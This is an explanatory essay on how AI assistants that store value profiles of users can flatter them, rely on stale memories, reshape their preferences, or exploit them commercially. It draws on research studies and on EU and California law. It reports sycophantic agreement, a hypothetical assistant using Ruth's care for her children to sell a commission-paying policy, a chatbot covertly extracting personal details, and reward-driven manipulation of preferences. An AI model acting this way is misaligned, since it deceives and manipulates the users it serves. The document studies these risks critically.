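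Agreement isn't always a fault, since Ruth may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. The 6.97-point increase is far smaller than the largest in the table, but the two studies used different tasks and definitions. Together they suggest that profiles often increase unwarranted agreement, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the test.

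Tests designed to provoke failures find much higher failure rates. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions whose answers should not depend on the user's beliefs, and the median model let stored memories bias its answer in 97% of cases. In a second set of cases, the median model brought in memories from an unrelated part of the user's life 53% of the time. These figures show that such failures are easy to provoke, but they don't measure how often users encounter them, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail.

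Using memory less is one remedy, but a model that ignored everything Ruth had said would be useless to her as a personal assistant. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that existing methods for reducing excessive personalization helped only a little and often weakened useful personalization. However, PersistBench found that a model's failure rates were only weakly related to how well it used relevant memories, so a developer may be able to reduce failures without making the model worse at using those memories.

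Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its reply with one written without the profile. They haven't tested this as a remedy. Suppose Ruth, whose profile contains many notes about thrift, asks whether she was wrong to tell her sister that an expensive wedding was a waste of money. If the assistant defended her only when it had her profile, it could discard that reply. The comparison would not catch flattery that also appears without the profile, and even the least sycophantic model in the table failed to suggest any fault in 30% of its replies without a profile.

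### Inferences that go out of date

Suppose Ruth buys her house in September. Her assistant still has thirty remarks she made about saving for it, and in December it still steers her toward the cheapest sofa. Each remark was true when she made it, so checking their accuracy then would have found nothing wrong.

This problem occurs in real systems. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 14 people reviewed what ChatGPT had saved about them. They found the memories generally accurate, but several noticed some that were outdated or came from one-off conversations they didn't consider meaningful. *AlpsBench* (2026), a test based on real dialogues, found that models had difficulty with changing preferences and with information that users only implied. Ruth, for example, might never say that she has stopped saving, and the only sign might be a question about how to bleed a radiator.

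Different parts of a person also change at different speeds. *DynamicMem* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for combining everything about a user in one profile that either stays fixed or changes without a cause. It simulates users over 15 months, during which events in their lives change their attributes, habits and preferences. Buying a house could change Ruth's spending within a week without changing her concern for her children.

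An up-to-date memory can also be used at the wrong moment. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a role-play in which the companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's fear of thunder, which it had stored in memory. Deleting the memory would have been the wrong fix, since the user might want comfort in a real storm. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system can choose between ignoring a memory, limiting its use, updating it and using it.

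One way to deal with outdated evidence is to let it lose weight over time:

*w* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the age of a remark and *h* is its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its weight. With a half-life of six months, thirty remarks from a year ago would count for as much as seven or eight new ones. But Ruth's love for her children would fade from the profile at the same rate if she stopped mentioning them. People don't repeat what they consider obvious, so using the same half-life for every remark would tend to erase their most settled values.

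Inferences could instead expire when the circumstances behind them change. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* proposes letting users mark events as completed, as Ruth could do for the house purchase. *STALE* (2026), which tests models on 400 cases of outdated information about users, favors a system that explicitly judges whether a memory is still valid and archives it if not. It also warns that a mistaken update could lead an assistant to overrule a preference the user still has. To reduce that risk, the assistant could ask Ruth whether she still wants to keep spending low when the house purchase goes through.

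One interviewee in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) asked for a "timed deletion function", and others wanted to view, edit and delete individual memories. These requests show that some users want control over old information, but not that timed deletion would improve the advice they receive.

### Whose values should count?

Expiry deals with users who change for their own reasons, but the assistant may itself cause the change. Suppose it wrongly infers, from little evidence, that Ruth values security above independence. It recommends safe jobs, fixed-rate loans and familiar holidays, and describes the alternatives only briefly. After two years, this advice might actually have made her more cautious, so that the profile that was wrong at first would now be accurate.

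Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyzed this problem mathematically. In their model, a person's reward function *R* depends on the person's state of mind *θ*, which the system's actions can change. In simplified form, the system tries to maximize

Σₜ *R*_θ(*a*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is its action at time *t*. If *θ* never changed, this total would have a clear meaning. When it does change, the designer has to decide which version of the person judges each action.

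Judging each action by what the person wants at that moment can reward manipulation. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so the first one scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more, so each later one scores +100. Once the system has shown him three, its total score is higher than if it had left him alone.

Following Bob's original wishes would protect him, but it could trap someone who was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted. The system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to doubt. Following original wishes can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he will hate the life if his assistant pushes him into it. An assistant that follows his original ambition will keep pushing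 him anyway.

A user's future approval is not a safe guide either, because users may come to approve of whatever changed them. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, she may end up contentedly eating fast food and grateful for the help, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

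Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all, and each has a weakness.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to satisfy |
| The user at the start | It may hold users to wishes they have outgrown |
| The user at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the user comes to approve of it |
| The user as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping users change for the better, and may still influence them badly |
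| The user at each moment, with all influence forbidden | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user now, ignoring later effects | It may still choose harmful influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
| One version of the user that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make the moral choice |
| Every possible version of the user, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

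This analysis also shows a limit to letting users correct their profiles. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically asking people again may not free them from an earlier preference, because someone the system has kept in a certain state of mind may sincerely ask to stay in it. If Ruth's assistant asked her after two years whether she valued security, she would honestly say yes, and her answer would not reveal what had happened.

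The examples are deliberately simple. They show what a system could gain by influencing people, but they don't measure how much today's assistants do so. The problem remains even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what each version of the person wants. They are cautiously optimistic, since people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of which self matters most. For example, a friend might encourage Derek to write for a summer and then ask him how it was going.

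### Handing over the judgment

Users may also invite this influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and university researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users delegating moral judgments to the model, which could let the model's values replace their own. In a moderate case, a user might ask the model whether they are a good person, while in a severe case they might trust only the model's ethical guidance.

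Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of three harms: distorted beliefs, value judgments that weren't the user's own, or actions that didn't reflect the user's values. Less than 1% of conversations on software development did.

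The researchers also grouped 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. Most often, the model judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic or narcissistic. Nearly all the users had asked for these judgments, and they rarely pushed back.

Sharma and colleagues found no user in the main sample who had actually adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect a case only if the user recognized the harm and expressed it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed would often see nothing to regret. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately and didn't compare users with and without stored profiles, so the study can't show whether anyone gradually came to resemble a profile.

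User ratings are unlikely to correct the problem. In a separate sample of rated conversations, people gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. Ratings were far below average when conversations showed signs that the distortion had actually happened, partly because those signs often included regret. A company that trained on immediate approval could therefore reward a model for giving verdicts.

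Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts they had written to invite this kind of dependence. Choosing the highest-scoring reply did not substantially change the share of replies that encouraged dependence, so ordinary training for good behavior may not be enough to prevent it.

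Their description of a harmless conversation suggests instead training the model to help users clarify their own values and to offer several perspectives. If Ruth asks whether her brother is selfish for never visiting their mother, the assistant could ask what she thinks he owes their mother and whether she knows why he stays away. It could still tell her plainly if she had misremembered something he wrote.

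The assistant could also sometimes show Ruth what it would tell a different kind of user. One woman who used TalkTuner became curious about the answers the chatbot gave other kinds of people, and thought that seeing them could be helpful. Next to its usual cautious advice about a job, Ruth's assistant could show what it would tell someone who put independence first, so that she could consider both options even if she still chose the cautious one.

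## How could an accurate picture of a user's values be used against the user?

In the cases so far, the company behind Ruth's assistant wanted it to help her. Suppose instead that the company earns a commission on life insurance. Ruth has told the assistant about the Christmas Eve shift she refused, and it has correctly inferred that caring for her family is one of her most important values. After buying the house, she asks how to organize her finances. The assistant replies that a mother who gave up double pay to be with her children will want them to be safe whatever happens, and it recommends a policy. That policy costs $30 a month more than an equivalent one that pays no commission, which adds up to $7,200 over 20 years.

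Everything the assistant wrote about Ruth is true, so correcting her profile wouldn't protect her. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy," in which responses sound caring but are meant to steer people or extract information from them. A system can reflect someone's values accurately and still work against their interests. Only 35% of the participants in that study believed that AI can have human values, but a system can use Ruth's concern for her children without sharing it.

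### How a confidence becomes a sales pitch

The assistant first needs Ruth to talk. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, repeated conversation did more than personalization to make people feel close to the model, so regular use may be enough to gain a user's trust. A system can also actively seek information. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot with a public task, such as planning trips, and a hidden task of finding out personal details, and shows in a simulation that models of the time could already do both.

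The system can then use what it has learned to choose an offer and describe it in terms the user cares about. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes an experiment in which models drew personal information out of users, then worked sponsored content into their replies. With GPT-4o, 13% more participants said the model had influenced them than in a version without advertising. Self-reports miss influence that people didn't notice.

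Human salespeople also listen before they make an offer. The clearest difference between a salesperson and an AI assistant is the role each plays. Ruth would know that a salesperson at her kitchen table worked for the insurer, but she thinks of the assistant as hers, and it has months of her private conversations. Yun and colleagues argue that AI is different because people have evolved ways of sensing human motives, whereas a chatbot's objectives are hidden in its training and it has no reputation to lose. This argument is only partly convincing, because swindlers fool people face to face, and a company has a reputation even if its chatbot doesn't.

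Yun and colleagues recommend separating supportive content from suggestions and making the system's intent visible. Ruth's assistant could answer her question about money, then show the policy in a separate box that states the commission. This would help only if the commission had no effect on the answer outside the box. Showing the system's reasoning isn't enough, because the participants in the study could read it but couldn't check whether it served their interests.

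### Shared values and trust

If the assistant seems to care about the same things as Ruth, she may trust it more. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested this with 89 people, who first completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. Each then received advice from five software agents about an imagined hostage rescue. The first agent's advice expressed the person's two most important values, the next agent's the third and fourth, and so on. An agent whose advice expressed security, for example, recommended handing the kidnapper over to the police.

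The study's manipulation of value similarity failed because participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first. The researchers dropped the categories and used participants' own ratings instead. Perceived similarity of values correlated with trust at 0.46, and more than 72% of participants chose to take the agent they had ranked highest on both. But participants rated similarity and trust together after each piece of advice, so someone who liked the advice may have rated the agent highly on both. The study therefore doesn't show that a system can gain trust by copying a user's values.

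*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) reports that when pairs of language models discussed housing in English, trust averaged 4.5 between models with identical values and 2.1 between those with the least similar values. Such simulations add little evidence, because the models may only have been reproducing what people write about trust.

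A later experiment randomly varied whether a model matched people's opinions, instead of their values. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with a GPT-5 model. The model argued for one side, whatever the person thought. People trusted it more when it shared their opinion, and found it more competent, warm and persuasive. The correlations were moderate, at most 0.29 for trust. Matching the model's personality to the user's did not help, and introverts trusted an introverted model less than extroverts did.

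However, people changed their minds more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Some of this may be a statistical artifact, since people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the second time, and the study had no comparison group without a conversation. A model also presumably has little to persuade people of when they already agree with it. The danger may come when the conversation moves to another topic. If Ruth trusts the assistant because it shares her views on family, she may accept its choice of insurance, about which she has no opinion. Eder and colleagues did not test whether trust carries over in this way.

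Greater trust also doesn't always change behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust but did not consistently affect their donations.

### Does personal information make a model more persuasive?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online for about ten minutes. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side of a topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after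 the debate.

The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

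Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human about 64.4% of the time. An 81.2% increase turns even odds into odds of 1.812 to 1, a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812.

The effect of the personal information is the difference between GPT-4's persuasiveness with and without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The odds were 48.7% higher with the information, with a confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. By the same conversion, GPT-4 would be more persuasive with the information about 60% of the time, but the data are compatible with anything from 49% to 69%, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the information helped at all.

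Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit more precisely in a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change their views on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers personalized them in three ways. They put people's initial opinions and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age and party, and used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade each person.

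They measured opinions on a 100-point scale. The table compares the average effect of personalization with that of other changes.

| Change to the model | Extra opinion change (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | +2.32 |

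No form of personalization added more than one point in any of the experiments, while the prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points in total. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. On political issues, a stream of misleading claims seems more dangerous than a message tailored to its reader.

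### Why the results differ

These two projects conflict less than their main findings make it seem. Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval includes a very small benefit, and their most striking figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, not with GPT-4 lacking a profile. The debates were also unusual because participants argued an assigned side, which tended to push them further toward that side, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to their personal information.

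The length of the conversation may matter too. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three rounds, so it had little chance to learn about its opponent. In a longer conversation, a model can pick up much of what a profile contains, which is probably one reason personalization added so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

Both projects mainly used demographic and political information, and values might work better. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that effective personalization requires richer characteristics, such as personality traits or moral foundations, the basic concerns behind people's moral judgments. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that messages ChatGPT wrote to match readers' psychological profiles had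 significantly more influence than unmatched messages. But the measures included how persuasive readers found a message, and Eder and colleagues found that such ratings can point in the opposite direction from actual changes of opinion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing, in which the persuader presents a position in terms of the audience's moral values. It did significantly worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. This counts against the idea that appeals to values are especially persuasive. But the models had no questionnaire scores showing what each person valued, so they may have appealed to the wrong values.

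An experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) did use people's real values, which the researchers inferred from survey answers. OpenAI's o3 was better than human persuaders at getting people to choose a particular proposal. However, persuaders could succeed by appealing to people's existing values or by changing them, so the result doesn't show how much knowing those values helps. It suggests that a capable persuader may not need to know them. For example, the assistant could make Ruth worry about her children's safety even if she had never mentioned them.

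If a persuader uses a profile, its accuracy matters. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that messages written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies. Making Ruth's profile accurate enough to help her would therefore also make it more useful to a seller.

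Even a small average benefit could be worthwhile to a company that already has the profiles, since tailoring another message costs almost nothing. The political experiments also can't show what a company gains by choosing whom to approach. An insurer might use value profiles to find the people who worry most about their families, then send them all the same advertisement. Choosing insurance also differs from forming a political opinion. Ruth has probably thought about taxes for years, but she may choose an insurance policy in ten minutes.

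### What a value profile gives away

Ruth's values can also expose facts she never stated. For example, a profile with tradition at the top suggests that the user may be religious. Ordinary conversation contains many such clues.

Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, income, location and place of birth. In one example, someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make that maneuver. The best model was about 85% accurate and cost roughly a hundredth as much as human labelers. Anonymizing software did not prevent the inferences, because models also used cues such as local phrases. The eight attributes did not include religion, politics or health.

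In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess the political side of about 2,000 Reddit users from their comments on other topics. Each user was popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. When the researchers combined the model's most confident guesses about each person, it scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. On a debating site where users had stated their own party, the score was 0.69. Comments on religion, economics and health revealed more than comments on sports or music, but references to Tesla or Taylor Swift could also reveal a person's side. The Reddit users were committed partisans, so most people's politics would probably be harder to guess.

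Health is even easier to infer when people ask for help with it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports exposure rates of 95.0% for current or past mental health conditions and about 92% for a history of counseling. These high rates are not surprising, since the conversations were about mental health. It is more worrying that the risk was about the same for people in mild and severe distress, and that a single conversation could also reveal a person's occupation and sexual orientation.

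Dialogue systems store some of this information. Dash and colleagues estimated that 7% of the ChatGPT memories they examined contained data in the GDPR's most protected categories, and that 54% of participants had at least one such memory. Most of these memories concerned health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information unless the user asked it to. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o labeled the memories and agreed with the researchers on only 74% of a sample, but they are high enough to suggest that the policy often failed.

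Deleting a memory may not remove what a system can conclude from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The request may go into memory, but a model can also infer the person's position at work, their relationship with their manager and something about their health. Even if the request were deleted, the model could infer these things again from other messages.

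Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's own company using inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using them. Similarly, 70% of Yun and colleagues' participants did not feel uneasy about seeing an AI analyze their chats, but 85% were concerned about companies building value profiles.

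A user also can't consent on behalf of the people they talk about. When Ruth complains about her mother's politics or her brother's drinking, the assistant can build a picture of them, though they may never have used it. Yun and colleagues want systems to show what they infer about other people as well as about the user.

Users could reveal less by wording their questions differently. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite requests so they no longer point to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of the rewritten requests prevented the system from attributing the sensitive information to the user. But this also keeps a personal assistant from tailoring its answers to the user. If Ruth asked about "a parent considering evening shifts", the assistant couldn't use anything it knew about her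 children.

### European law on inferred facts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and to data about health or sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required a public body to publish online officials' declarations of interests, which named their spouses or partners. The declarations didn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could deduce it from the partner's name. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law's special protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly (case C-184/20). In 2024, it treated orders for medicines from online pharmacies as health data, even though customers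 might have been buying for someone else (case C-21/23).

If Ruth's assistant noted that she is probably Catholic because she asks for feast-day recipes, the GDPR would very likely give that note special protection. Her score of +1.37 for caring is less clearly protected, because the GDPR mentions philosophical beliefs but not values, and a concern for one's family hardly reveals a philosophy. The score would still be personal data, so Ruth could ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected, and object to its use for direct marketing, which the company would then have to stop. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, but this rule would rarely apply to persuasion, because the user makes the final decision.

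### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since February 2025. The main ban applies only when a system meets several conditions, and Ruth's insurance might not meet them all.

| Condition | Ruth's insurance |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, if it hides the commission |
| They appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision | Possibly, since she doesn't learn about the cheaper policy |
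| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, if she would have bought the cheaper one |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Doubtful for an extra $30 a month |

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, and it also applies only where significant harm is involved. That list doesn't include devotion to one's children, which may be what makes Ruth easiest to persuade. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. Another provision bans certain systems that infer people's political or religious views from biometric data, such as images of their faces, but it doesn't cover inferences from text.

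Older consumer law may protect Ruth better. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, hiding the commercial purpose of a message is misleading if it is likely to affect a purchase, whether or not it causes significant harm. A separate EU regulation, which took effect in October 2025, forbids using profiles based on specially protected data to target online political advertisements, so a campaign could not lawfully use Ruth's inferred religion to choose which advertisement to show her.

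### California's approach

California's Consumer Privacy Act addresses inferences more directly than the GDPR does. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes and similar characteristics. A value profile closely fits that description. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people's right to know what a business holds about them includes inferences the business generated itself.

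California's protection is weaker in other ways. The EU generally requires a company to get explicit consent before using specially protected data, whereas Californians usually have to opt out of uses they dislike. They can tell a business not to sell their information or share it for advertising across different companies' services, and they can limit some uses of sensitive information. The law's list of sensitive information includes health and religious and philosophical beliefs, but not political opinions. If Ruth lived in California, she could probably find out that an assistant had profiled her values, but only if she thought to ask.

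### Advertising and memory

Within these limits, companies' own policies determine much of what happens. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that users could turn off personalization. It also planned to keep advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertisements, except those on subjects such as religion, health or politics. Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) that Claude would remain free of advertising.

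An insurer can target Ruth with an advertisement even if advertisers can't read her chats. It can pay the company that runs the assistant to show the advertisement to suitable people, and the company can use her history to decide that she is one of them. Her profile never leaves the company, and she may never learn why she saw the advertisement. Rules about sensitive topics might not help either, because a conversation about Christmas decorations isn't obviously about health, religion or politics.

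The promise that advertisements won't influence answers matters more in Ruth's case. If the company kept it, the assistant could not recommend the expensive policy in its answer, although an advertisement for the policy might appear below. Ruth can't check this from a single reply, but an outside auditor could check it by asking for insurance advice many times with the same profile and changing only which insurers were paying.
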